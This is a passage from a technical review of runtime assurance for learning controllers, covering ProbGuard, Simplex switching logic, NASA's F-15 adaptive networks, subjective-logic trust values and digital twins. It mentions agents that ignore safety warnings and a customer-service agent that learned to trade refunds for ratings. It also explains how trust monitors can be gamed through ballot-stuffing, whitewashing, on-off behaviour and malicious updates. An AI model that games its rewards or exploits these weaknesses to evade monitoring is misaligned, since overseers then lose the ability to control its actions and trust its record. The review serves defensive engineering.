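ProbGuard estimates such a chain from recorded runs before deployment and does not update it afterwards. While the system operates, the monitor calculates the probability that the system will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For a rule with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. For example, when a traffic light turns green and the road is clear, the countdown starts at 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, and the car breaks the rule if it has not moved off by the end.

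Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven scenarios in the Apollo driving simulator, all of which led to a collision or a traffic offence. For driving, they left out the correction for zero counts because certifying the accuracy of the corrected chain would have taken too many runs. They learned each chain from 30 runs of its scenario, fewer than certification requires, to find out whether the warnings would still be useful.

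The monitor warned before every violation. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation. One of these violations was a collision, where the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead, barely longer than the 0.3 seconds the truck's brakes need to take hold. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the collision warning to almost 24 seconds and the longest warning to 38.66 seconds. However, a stricter threshold can stop a vehicle that would have driven on safely.

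The 15.84-second warning was for a car that should have stopped within ten seconds of approaching a yellow light. If the violation counts from the end of those ten seconds, the alarm came more than five seconds before the car approached the light. The chain was built from runs of the same scenario, so the alarm may have been early because that scenario usually ended in a violation. The method would then help less on a road where the truck has no record of earlier runs.

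Wang and colleagues tested language-model agents on simulated household tasks. In one example, an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent plans to leave and the probability of staying safe is 86%, below a threshold of 90%, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's instructions that states the rule and the reason. The agent can then turn off the stove before leaving. Such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% as many tasks as without the monitor. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than with warnings.

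The agent can ignore a warning, so on a truck the alarm would have to start the fallback directly. The check also takes time, less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 for the vehicles. At 22 m/s, a truck travels 2.2 m in 100 milliseconds, so if the fallback has to wait for the result, it needs a gap of about 19 m instead of 17 m.

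## The case for restricting actions whatever has been learned

Forecasts based on past driving are least reliable when the gap-keeper starts to behave in a new way. Another approach, runtime assurance, does not rely on predicting what the gap-keeper will do. The gap-keeper may learn anything, but the truck carries out a command only if the fallback could still prevent a collision afterwards. A forecast can let the fallback start earlier, but the guarantee does not depend on one. The "enforcers" that de Niz describes work this way.

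### The Simplex architecture

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) traces runtime assurance back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while it runs. Sha developed the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The architecture combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a verified fallback that is safe, and logic that switches control between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

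*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but cannot prove it for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and then a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

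A control command is harder to check, because engineers often cannot tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking the resulting state instead. The system rejects any command that might take it beyond what the fallback can handle, and accepts the others without checking that they are right. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with over 25 years of use. While the sophisticated controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range that the simpler one can stabilise.

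According to Sha, engineers still have to verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the fallback or the switching logic, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed possible. The row hammer attack, which changes another program's memory, would break the first condition. Sha suggests building the fallback into a chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it.

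### The switching condition

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the rule formally. Let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the two trucks touch. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. Now let F(s, a) be the set of all states that the system might reach up to the next check if it takes action a in state s. The switching logic allows the action only if

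F(s, a) ⊆ R,

which means that every one of those states lies in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

If the system is in R and the logic allows an action, the system is still in R at the next check. If the logic rejects the action, the fallback takes over, and by definition it also keeps the system in R. A system that starts in R therefore never becomes unsafe. This proof of safety does not depend on how the controller chose its action, so it holds however much the controller has learned since its last test.

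Phan and colleagues list several ways to test the condition. If the model allows only one outcome, engineers can simulate the next step. They can also calculate the set of all states the system could reach, or shrink R by the furthest the system could move in one step and switch whenever the system leaves the smaller region.

### The truck with ten checks a second

If the fallback takes over at once, it needs the gap of 17 m worked out earlier, or 16.7 m more exactly. Between two checks, however, the gap-keeper is in control. Suppose the truck checks every 0.1 s and the leader brakes hard just after a check. The fallback takes over at the next check, and its brakes take hold 0.3 s after that. The truck covers another 2.2 m in the extra tenth of a second, so it needs

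22 × (0.3 + 0.1) + 22²/12 − 22²/16 ≈ 18.9 m.

This is enough if the gap-keeper holds its speed. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², the truck is moving slightly faster when the fallback takes over, and it needs 19.3 m. At a gap of 19.1 m, the logic therefore allows the gap-keeper to hold its speed but not to accelerate that hard. At 18 m the logic allows neither, so the fallback takes over while the gap is still more than the 16.7 m it needs.

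Each additional tenth of a second between checks adds 2.2 m to the distance a truck needs, so one that checked twice a second would need almost 28 m. The calculation can be fast. Miller and colleagues measured how long the switching logic took in a simulation of one vehicle following another. Simulating one future took 0.07 milliseconds on average, and calculating every possible future took 1.71 milliseconds, during which the truck would travel less than 4 cm. With ten simplified aircraft, the averages rose to 50 and 114 milliseconds.

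This rule prohibits the truck from using its learned target of 14 m, however well the gap-keeper drives, because the fallback sets the limit. To allow shorter gaps, engineers have to improve the fallback. If it braked at 7 m/s² instead of 6, the truck would need only about 13.5 m even while accelerating, and 14 m would be acceptable.

### Changing a command instead of taking over

A switch replaces the gap-keeper's command completely, even when a small correction would be enough. When the learner proposes action a, a predictive safety filter instead looks for the closest action a* that satisfies the safety condition. To test a candidate, it plans a short sequence of further actions that ends in a state known to be safe. If the next search fails, the system can follow the rest of the previous plan.

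At a gap of 19.1 m, a filter would cut the truck's acceleration from 1 m/s² to about 0.5 instead of braking. If the gap shrank a little more, the filter would ease off the accelerator, whereas the fallback would brake at 6 m/s². Miller and colleagues describe a related method that blends the two controllers' commands, but they tested only switching between them.

Correcting a learner's mistakes can also keep it from learning to avoid them. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million steps per network. In one version, the fallback's command replaced every unrecoverable one, and the network learned from the replacement. When tested later without the correction, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. In the other version, the network received a penalty for its own unrecoverable command, and the fallback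 safely ended the run. These networks issued no unrecoverable commands in 1,000 test runs. A filter for a learning truck should therefore report each rejected command to the gap-keeper as a mistake.

### Retraining after each switch

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stays off after a switch to the fallback until someone turns it back on. Neural Simplex uses a neural network as the untrusted controller, retrains it while the fallback is in control, and then returns control to it automatically. During retraining, the network keeps proposing commands, but they have no effect on the system. A program simulates each command for one step, penalises it if it would have caused a switch, and updates the network. The network's parameters change only during retraining, so they are fixed whenever it is in control, although nobody has tested the updated version separately.

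Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback took over if it was about to come within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network regained control only at 0.81 m from the obstacle, which prevented rapid switching. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and stayed in control for an average of almost 16 seconds. These interventions produced about 71,000 updates.

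They then tested the network without the fallback, from 1,000 starting positions. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, and the number of runs in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met. The obstacles never moved, so the result is weak evidence of how a rover would perform in a new place. Even 8 such runs in 1,000 would be far too many for a truck, so a truck would still rely on the switch for its safety.

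The second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Phan and colleagues deliberately left its network undertrained. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later design that can also train the network on the fallback's actions, which avoids the need for simulation. Phan and colleagues had avoided this because the network might learn to imitate the fallback and lose performance.

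### Neural networks that learned in flight

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned during the flight. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the networks were meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft without any information about the damage. The engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the horizontal tail surfaces, or by changing how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The networks compared the aircraft's response with the desired one and added corrections to a conventional controller's commands.

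The engineers set the networks to ignore small errors and kept their weights, the parameters they learned, within fixed limits. The networks ran on a research computer, while the safety monitors ran on the flight-critical ones. If the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, acceleration and other quantities, it returned to the conventional controller alone.

This range did not protect the aircraft from a "hardover", a sudden and sustained extreme command. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a hardover test, apparently in the simulator. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, six times normal gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A limit on the current state acts too late if the system keeps moving towards danger afterwards, which is why the switching condition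 concerns future states.

NASA added a "floating limiter", which lets a network's command change quickly only within a window that slowly follows the command. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays there for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. With this limiter, the same hardover produced a peak of only about 2.3 g. The networks could still make large corrections, but only gradually.

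Within these limits, learning helped. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A more negative canard setting simulates more severe damage.

| Canard setting | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
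| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

However, the networks did not settle when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the −1.50 setting. Their weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft's response came closer to the desired one, but its margin against fast oscillations shrank. Bosworth warns that this could eventually make the structure vibrate. The networks received no measurement of the margin, so they could reduce it without any error appearing in their inputs. The limits on the weights were the more relevant protection, because the floating limiter reacts to rapid movement in one direction and would probably not have detected this either.

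Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool to calculate, during flight, how much confidence to place in a network's output. It treats each weight as a range of more or less probable values and derives an interval for the output. In the F-15 simulator, the interval was narrow before a canard failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed again as the network learned. They present only simulator results for the tool. A narrow interval shows only that the network's estimate has become precise, so the correction could still be wrong.

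### A recent aerospace system

Grosvenor and colleagues (2026) extend the Simplex pattern to engineering software. In their company's system, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, and a validated physical model makes the final decision. Violating a limit blocks the action, and good performance elsewhere cannot make up for it. They argue that control requires a check that can block an action, because a model may not follow an instruction to be careful.

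They tested the system on airflow simulations for aircraft shapes that were new to it. The share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases, with one attempt at each. They credit the rules with a 13-percentage-point improvement in how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. These figures measure useful work rather than accidents prevented, and a failed simulation causes no injuries, but they suggest that strict rules can improve a learned system's performance as well as restrict its actions.

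### If the physical model is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the model of the vehicle is correct. If the brakes were worn, the switching logic would allow gaps that are too short, as would a predictive simulation. NASA engineers had a similar problem with the F-15. They wanted to use a model of the forces on its structure as an onboard safety monitor, but the model needed too much memory. Bomben and colleagues add that it would not have been accurate enough either, since they had to adjust it after test flights. They flew only manoeuvres whose predicted worst load was at most 70% of the design limit.

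Defenders of runtime assurance can answer that this model covers brakes and roads, which engineers can measure, and does not go out of date when the gap-keeper learns. That is an advantage over a twin of the gap-keeper. But a gap-keeper that learns to brake often on a long descent may overheat the brakes and weaken the fallback. The switching logic would then have to check brake temperature as well.

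### If there is no way back to safety

A truck can stop, although stopping in a motorway lane is unsafe. An F-15 cannot stop in the air, so its conventional controller has to be able to keep flying the aircraft from whatever position the networks have left it in. The artificial pancreas's fallback can turn off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the system has to switch to it before the dose becomes excessive.

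Software agents often take actions that nobody can reverse. An email assistant cannot recall a confidential message once someone has read it. Shutting the agent down prevents further messages but does not repair the harm. Engineers can sometimes make it possible to stop or undo an action, for example by holding each message for ten minutes, keeping copies of deleted files or requiring a person to confirm a payment. The agent then works more slowly, and somebody has to notice the mistake in time.

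### If the rules miss the harm

For the trucks, a collision is easy to define, and the gap measures how close they are to one. Harm is much harder to define and measure for the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds for good ratings. A rule could limit each refund to €50, but the agent could still give refunds to customers who didn't deserve them, and many small refunds could add up to a large sum. There is also no physical law that predicts what a customer will do with a refund or what a programmer will do with a piece of code.

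Limits are still useful in such cases. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the system has to be safe even if the patient acts unsafely. Similarly, an agent with a spending limit and no access to the customer database cannot overspend or leak the database, whatever it has learned, as long as it cannot change its own permissions. This guarantee is much narrower than a guarantee that the agent will do no harm. If nobody can write a rule against a serious harm, a consistent defender of restrictions would deny the agent the actions that could cause it.

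### Needless interventions

A safety switch has to act on what might happen, so most of its interventions turn out to be unnecessary. If each truck's gap falls below the limit once every ten hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each drive 50 hours a week would have 5,000 interventions a week. In nearly all of them, the leader would not have braked.

On the F-15, the limiter sometimes disconnected the networks when they were most needed. Larson and colleagues report that this happened almost immediately in a few simulated cases with the most severe damage. Severe damage requires large, fast corrections, which can look like a hardover. To reduce this problem, NASA used different limits before, during and after a failure. Bosworth reports that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive inputs by the pilot.

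For the truck, the simplest remedy is a longer target gap. If the gap-keeper aims for 22 m, the gap can vary by more than 2 m before the switching logic has to reject even full acceleration. The longer gap uses some extra fuel and gives up most of what the gap-keeper has learned about following closely.

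## The case for a running trust value

The switching logic treats a gap-keeper on its first day the same as one that has run for a year without deviations. With a running trust value, the truck could take that record into account. Each check of the gap-keeper's behaviour raises or lowers the value, and the truck gives the gap-keeper more or less control accordingly. It might hold a new gap-keeper to a gap of 30 m, allow 25 m after a week without deviations, and return to 30 m after the first deviation.

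### Direct and indirect trust

*Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) distinguishes two sources of evidence for trust. Direct trust comes from the trustor's own experience with the trustee. Indirect trust comes from what other participants or a central authority report about the trustee's reputation. The trustor combines the two and considers the context, such as how much it could lose and whether anyone could repair the harm.

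*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) applies this to two delivery drones that meet in the air. One drone sends the other its digital twin as a declaration of how it will behave. The twin is a finite-state machine, a list of the states a drone can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Its 23 states include keeping speed, changing lanes and three strengths of braking. Engineers derive its safety rules with STPA, a hazard analysis that identifies control actions that are dangerous when taken, omitted or mistimed. One rule requires drones to stay at least 40 m apart.

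In flight, the second drone checks whether the first behaves as its twin declared. Agreement raises direct trust. After a deviation, the second drone avoids the first, slows down or stops. Drones also share their experiences of the first drone, which build its reputation. Iqbal and colleagues illustrate the design with a published delivery scenario. They don't measure how often the design would misjudge a drone, and they give no formula for calculating trust from agreement.

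Agreement between a system's declared and actual behaviour is evidence of honesty, which is only part of safety. A drone can pass at 5 m, as it declared it would, and still be too close to be safe. The observer therefore has to check the declared behaviour against the safety rules before comparing it with the actual behaviour.

*Trial by Twin* (Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi, 2025) uses machine learning to estimate how well a drone swarm coordinates, and treats this rate as the indicator of trust. Its three types of model use data from simulated swarms, including the health of each drone's sensors and its position in the communication network. Lasaris reports that the researchers tested the method against several attacks on trust and that support vector regression, a standard technique for predicting a quantity, estimated the rate effectively, but Lasaris gives no error rates. Coordination is also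 an imperfect sign of good intent, since a drone with a failing sensor may coordinate badly, while a malicious one may coordinate perfectly until it attacks.

Indirect trust in the truck's gap-keeper would come from reports by other trucks that use the same one. Once each truck learns separately, those reports describe programs that are related to this truck's gap-keeper but no longer the same.

### Counting evidence with subjective logic

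Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang describes in a 2016 book of that name, turns a record of checks into a trust value and also shows how much evidence the value rests on. Suppose r checks conformed to the expected behaviour and s deviated from it. Then

belief = r/(r + s + 2),

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The three always add up to 1. Before the first check, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as evidence arrives. To get a single number, the assessor adds to the belief a share of the uncertainty. This share is the base rate, the probability that the assessor would assign without any evidence. With a base rate of one half, the result is

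expected value = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

After 98 conforming checks and no deviations, belief is 0.98, uncertainty is 0.02 and the expected value is 0.99. Tracking uncertainty separately is useful because very different amounts of evidence can produce the same expected value. A gap-keeper with no record and one that conformed 500 times and deviated 500 times both have an expected value of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.002.

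Now suppose the gap-keeper updates itself. The 98 checks concern the old version, so the assessor may decide to count only part of them.

| Share of evidence kept | Conforming checks counted | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Half | 49 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| One fifth | 19.6 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One tenth | 9.8 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the truck requires a value of at least 0.95, the gap-keeper stays in control when the assessor keeps a fifth of the evidence and loses control when the assessor keeps a tenth. The 98 checks can't show which share is right, because they all took place before the update. The discount is therefore a choice, although the resulting value looks like a measurement. To measure the discount, engineers would have to compare behaviour before and after many earlier updates, and the next update might still be different.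 Conservative Bayesian methods replace the discount with a stated belief about the change, but somebody has to supply that belief too.

### Safety arguments that change in use

A trust value can also keep a safety case up to date. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, engineers attach a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to a claim in the safety case. If confidence drops below that minimum, the claim reopens for review. After an update, engineers sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain ones, and decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety. Only the design-time part of this framework exists so far.

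Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe how to calculate the confidence. Their example is a learned component that finds traffic cones around motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. They convert these counts into an opinion, which consists of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor. In use, a monitor records a violation whenever the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance in one camera image. After every ten images, the monitor calculates a new opinion and uses it to update the old one.

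The update first adds the new evidence to the old. It then applies a penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the violations in the latest ten images, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

The truck example shows why the penalty matters. After the 98 conforming checks, suppose one of the next ten deviates. Counting alone gives an expected value of 108/110, or 0.98, and the gap-keeper stays in control. If the penalty removes a share of the belief equal to the latest disbelief, 1/12, the value drops to 0.90, and the gap-keeper needs another 110 conforming checks to get back to 0.95. The truck then reacts at once to a single deviation, but 0.90 is no longer an estimate of how often the gap-keeper behaves well, since it deviated only once in 108 checks. Herd and Heinemann accept this departure from Bayesian statistics to get a fast response.

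They tested the method on a few simulated drives. Confidence fell when the component missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. It rose steadily on a stretch without violations, and a short night drive left considerable uncertainty. The results are curves of confidence over time, so they do not show how many dangers the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

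Two features of the test would cause problems on a real road. The simulator knew where every cone was, but a truck cannot count the cones it misses. The monitor also counts an image without cones as a success, so an hour on a motorway without roadworks would raise confidence in the cone detector.

### A separate value for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) partly address this by keeping a separate opinion for each situation, such as rain at night. For the truck, 98 conforming checks on dry roads would leave the value for wet roads at 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1. If the truck estimates only an 80% probability that the road is wet, a deviation adds 0.8 to the deviation count for wet roads and 0.2 to the count for dry roads. An overall value combines the values for all situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

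The first test simulated 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations whose failure rates were known. The estimates approached the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. The simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test the splitting of evidence.

Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a trained object detector and a set of 10,000 road images. These are some of the results for people in the images:

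| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show how badly the detector performs in fog. There are only 22 observations in fog, so the true share it finds there could plausibly be from 10% to 44%, but even 44% is far below 65%. Combining the separate opinions gave the same overall expected value as pooling all the images, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Much of the added uncertainty comes from situations with few observations.

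Trust values are also easy to distort in situations with little evidence. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, even small amounts raised the value for fog noticeably. Changing their assumed starting base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 also moved the value for fog from 0.22 to 0.28, but hardly changed the value for clear days.

Defining more situations makes each trust value more relevant but leaves less evidence for it. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which a truck would rarely meet. The method also has no trust value for a situation that nobody listed. Its most serious limit for a component that learns is that it assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, which Herd and colleagues warn can make it overconfident when a component's behaviour drifts.

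### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A trust value can also express confidence in the assumptions behind a safety proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. Engineers can prove that it will avoid obstacles and keep track of the pipeline if it responds to commands as modelled and its sonar readings are accurate within known limits. Strong currents or murky water can violate these assumptions. The vehicle may still be safe when that happens, so the probability that all the assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

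Some assumptions matter only at certain times. For example, whether the detector tends to miss obstacles no longer matters once the vehicle has detected one, and false alarms don't matter when it has detected nothing. A logical formula specifies which assumptions count in each case, so that irrelevant ones don't lower confidence needlessly. The printed formula swaps these two assumptions, apparently by mistake, so engineers who copied it would watch for the wrong error in both cases.

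Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining assumptions gives the right answer only if they are independent. Suppose heavy rain lowers the probability that the truck's radar is reliable and the probability that the road has enough grip to 0.7 each. The product is 0.49, but the actual probability that both assumptions hold could be anywhere from 0.4, if they never fail together, to 0.7, if they always do.

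Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, develop the idea into a three-step method. Engineers prove safety under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs. The monitors must be calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in 90% of the moments when its monitor gives a confidence of 0.9. The researchers derive limits on the calibration error for two ways of combining confidence, a product and a weighted average. They also limit how far the result can exceed the true probability, but only for the product. In the rain example, the average would be 0.7, which is correct only if radar and grip always fail together.

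Tests of the method used an underwater vehicle and a simpler control task, the "mountain car", both with neural-network controllers. The combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones and were better calibrated. Methods that learned from data how to combine the monitors did better still when there was enough data linking the monitors to the assumptions.

The proof in this method covers one particular neural network, so it no longer applies if the network keeps learning, even when every monitored assumption holds. For a truck that keeps learning, the method could instead use the safety proof for the switching logic, which holds whatever the gap-keeper has learned, and monitor that proof's assumptions about the brakes, the road and the delay.

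### From checks to hours

A value of 0.99 per check sounds high, but the truck may perform 3,600 checks an hour. If 1% of them deviate, that makes 36 deviations an hour. An hour without any deviation is therefore unlikely. After 98 conforming checks, with the same starting assumption and a deviation rate that is constant but unknown, its probability is

99/(99 + 3,600) ≈ 2.7%.

A trust value does not separate dangerous deviations from harmless ones, such as a command that comes slightly late, so it gives no failure rate if most deviations are harmless, as a defender of trust values can argue. If every deviation were dangerous, the truck would need about 360 million conforming checks, or 100,000 hours, before the expected rate fell to the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

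The checks may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ninety-eight consecutive seconds on an empty road are closer to one observation than to 98. Herd and Heinemann assume that their groups of ten images are independent of each other and plan to relax this assumption in later work.

### Good behaviour that does not last

A long record can make a trust value slow to react. Suppose a gap-keeper conforms 100,000 times and then, after an update, deviates at every check. With simple counting, its expected value stays at or above 0.95 for the first 5,262 deviations, which is nearly an hour and a half at one check per second.

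The usual reply is to give older evidence less weight. The truck could multiply all its earlier counts by 0.99 before adding each new result. The record then never exceeds the equivalent of 100 checks, and five deviations in a row are enough to push the value below 0.95. Lasaris lists a related effect among its open challenges, "trust erosion", in which a trust score decays when too few interactions support it. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, but they leave the details to future work.

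Ageing also has drawbacks. With a factor of 0.99, the value can never rise above about 0.99, however long the truck drives well. A deviation also loses 99% of its weight after about 460 checks, or less than eight minutes, so the value for a gap-keeper that deviates once every ten minutes never drops below about 0.98. With slower ageing, such deviations would affect the value for longer, but the value would react later to a sudden change.

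Neither counting nor ageing gives any warning before the first deviation. If a logic bomb makes the gap-keeper accelerate while the leader brakes, the gap-keeper's trust value is highest just before the crash. Herd and Heinemann's immediate penalty also applies only after a violation, so the fallback has to be able to handle the first bad command.

### Attacks on reputation

Reputation lets a truck learn from others' experience, but it also lets others deceive the truck. Buhnova describes several such attacks. In ballot-stuffing, a group praises a bad participant, and in bad-mouthing, a group criticises a good one. In whitewashing, a participant with a bad reputation leaves and rejoins under a new identity. In an on-off attack, a participant alternates between good and bad behaviour to keep its average acceptable, much like the gap-keeper that deviates every ten minutes.

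Ballot-stuffing can greatly inflate a trust value. Suppose a truck has seen a gap-keeper conform ten times and deviate five times, which gives an expected value of 0.65. Five accomplices then each report 100 conforming checks. If the truck counts these reports like its own observations, the value rises to 0.99. If it gives them a tenth of the weight, the value rises to only 0.91, but fifty accomplices would bring it back to 0.99. Limiting the total weight of outside reports would prevent this, but the truck would then ignore most of an honest fleet's experience.

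Whitewashing, or escaping a bad record by taking a new identity, benefits anyone whose trust value is below a newcomer's, which is 0.5 when the base rate is one half. Lowering the base rate to 0.1 makes the attack less attractive, but an honest newcomer then needs 34 conforming checks instead of 18 to reach 0.95. Lasaris lists the choice of starting score as an unsolved problem. Updates raise the same difficulty. A supplier can escape a bad record by releasing a new version if every update erases the old record, but carrying the record over in full lets a malicious update inherit the trust its predecessor earned.

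Some researchers look for evidence that is harder to fake. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence from the physical radio channel between robots, independently of the data they exchange. For example, if the signals of five supposedly separate trucks come from one spot, a single attacker may be behind them. Ballotta and colleagues acknowledge that such signals are uncertain too. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) describes a method for groups of aerial vehicles that models each member's trustworthiness as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, estimates it from the evidence, and gives priority to data from more trusted members. In case studies on simulated data, the method improved surveillance and detected malicious members.

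### Thresholds set by consequence

How high a trust value has to be depends on what happens if the trust is misplaced. Let p be the probability that the gap-keeper will behave well, L the cost of trusting it wrongly, and c the cost of wrongly refusing to trust it. Trust then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and refusal one of pc, so the truck should trust the gap-keeper only if

p > L/(L + c).

At a gap of 25 m the fallback can still correct a bad command, so misplaced trust causes some hard braking. If that is 19 times as bad as losing the fuel saving, the threshold is 0.95, which a new gap-keeper reaches after just over 18 conforming checks. At 14 m the fallback would act too late. If a collision is ten million times as bad as losing the saving, the threshold is about 0.9999999, and the gap-keeper needs around ten million conforming checks. A truck that performs one check per second and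 drives 50 hours a week would take more than a year to collect them, even with no deviations and no evidence discounted after an update.

Buhnova recommends restricting a distrusted participant's functions adaptively, which limits the harm if the judgement is wrong. The truck could do this by choosing a gap of 30, 25 or 22 m based on its trust value, while the switching logic still prohibits any gap too short for the fallback to stop in.

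## Does the digital twin still describe a component that has learned?

Predictive simulation runs a digital twin to forecast the results of the gap-keeper's decisions, and some trust values are based on how often the gap-keeper does what its twin did. Both methods work only while the twin matches the gap-keeper. If engineers leave the twin unchanged while the gap-keeper learns, every improvement will look like a deviation. If they update the twin as well, it may pick up the gap-keeper's mistakes and stop being an independent check.

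### What each twin reports

Suppose engineers approved the gap-keeper to follow at 25 m and it has since learned to follow at 20 m. At 22 m/s the fallback needs a gap of 16.7 m, so 20 m is safe by 3.3 m. If worn brakes slow the truck at only 5 m/s² instead of 6, the fallback needs almost 25 m, and at 20 m the truck would hit the stationary leader at nearly 7 m/s. In a third case, a malicious update makes the truck follow at 14 m, but the twin supplied with the update specifies 20 m.

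| What happened | Twin fixed at 25 m | Twin updated with the gap-keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Safe improvement to 20 m | Alarm, gap 5 m too short | No alarm |
| 20 m with worn brakes | Alarm, gap 5 m too short | Alarm only if the simulation uses the true braking power |
| Real target 14 m, declared target 20 m | Alarm once the gap falls below 25 m | Simulation approves 20 m; alarm once the gap falls below that |

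The fixed twin raises the same alarm for the improvement and for the worn brakes, so the operator can't tell which one caused it. Simulating the fixed twin doesn't help, because it still follows at 25 m, where even the worn brakes are just good enough. If the operator tolerates deviations of 5 m to stop the false alarms, the monitor will miss the worn brakes too.

### Is a shared fault a "fair prediction"?

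The "fair prediction" is the doubtful case of the three in the timing paper by Cioroaica and colleagues. In this case, the component and its model share the same fault, and whether the prediction is fair depends on where that fault lies.

Suppose the gap-keeper's fault is that it follows too closely, and the twin does the same. If the simulation takes the braking power from a separate measurement, it will show the collision, and the prediction is fair. Suppose instead that the fault is the gap-keeper's outdated estimate of its worn brakes, and the simulation uses the same estimate. The simulation then wrongly predicts that the truck will stop with 3.3 m to spare, and the real truck crashes. The monitor detects nothing before the crash, because until then the real truck does exactly what its twin did.

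Different faults in the digital twin and the component, a case called "dishonest trust", can be better for the monitor than a shared fault, which produces no mismatch to detect. When the faults differ, the simulation may approve something that the component will not do, but the mismatch can show up at the component's first real decision.

The consistency check before deployment can find differing faults but not shared ones, and engineers would have to repeat it every time the component learns something.

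### Permitted ranges

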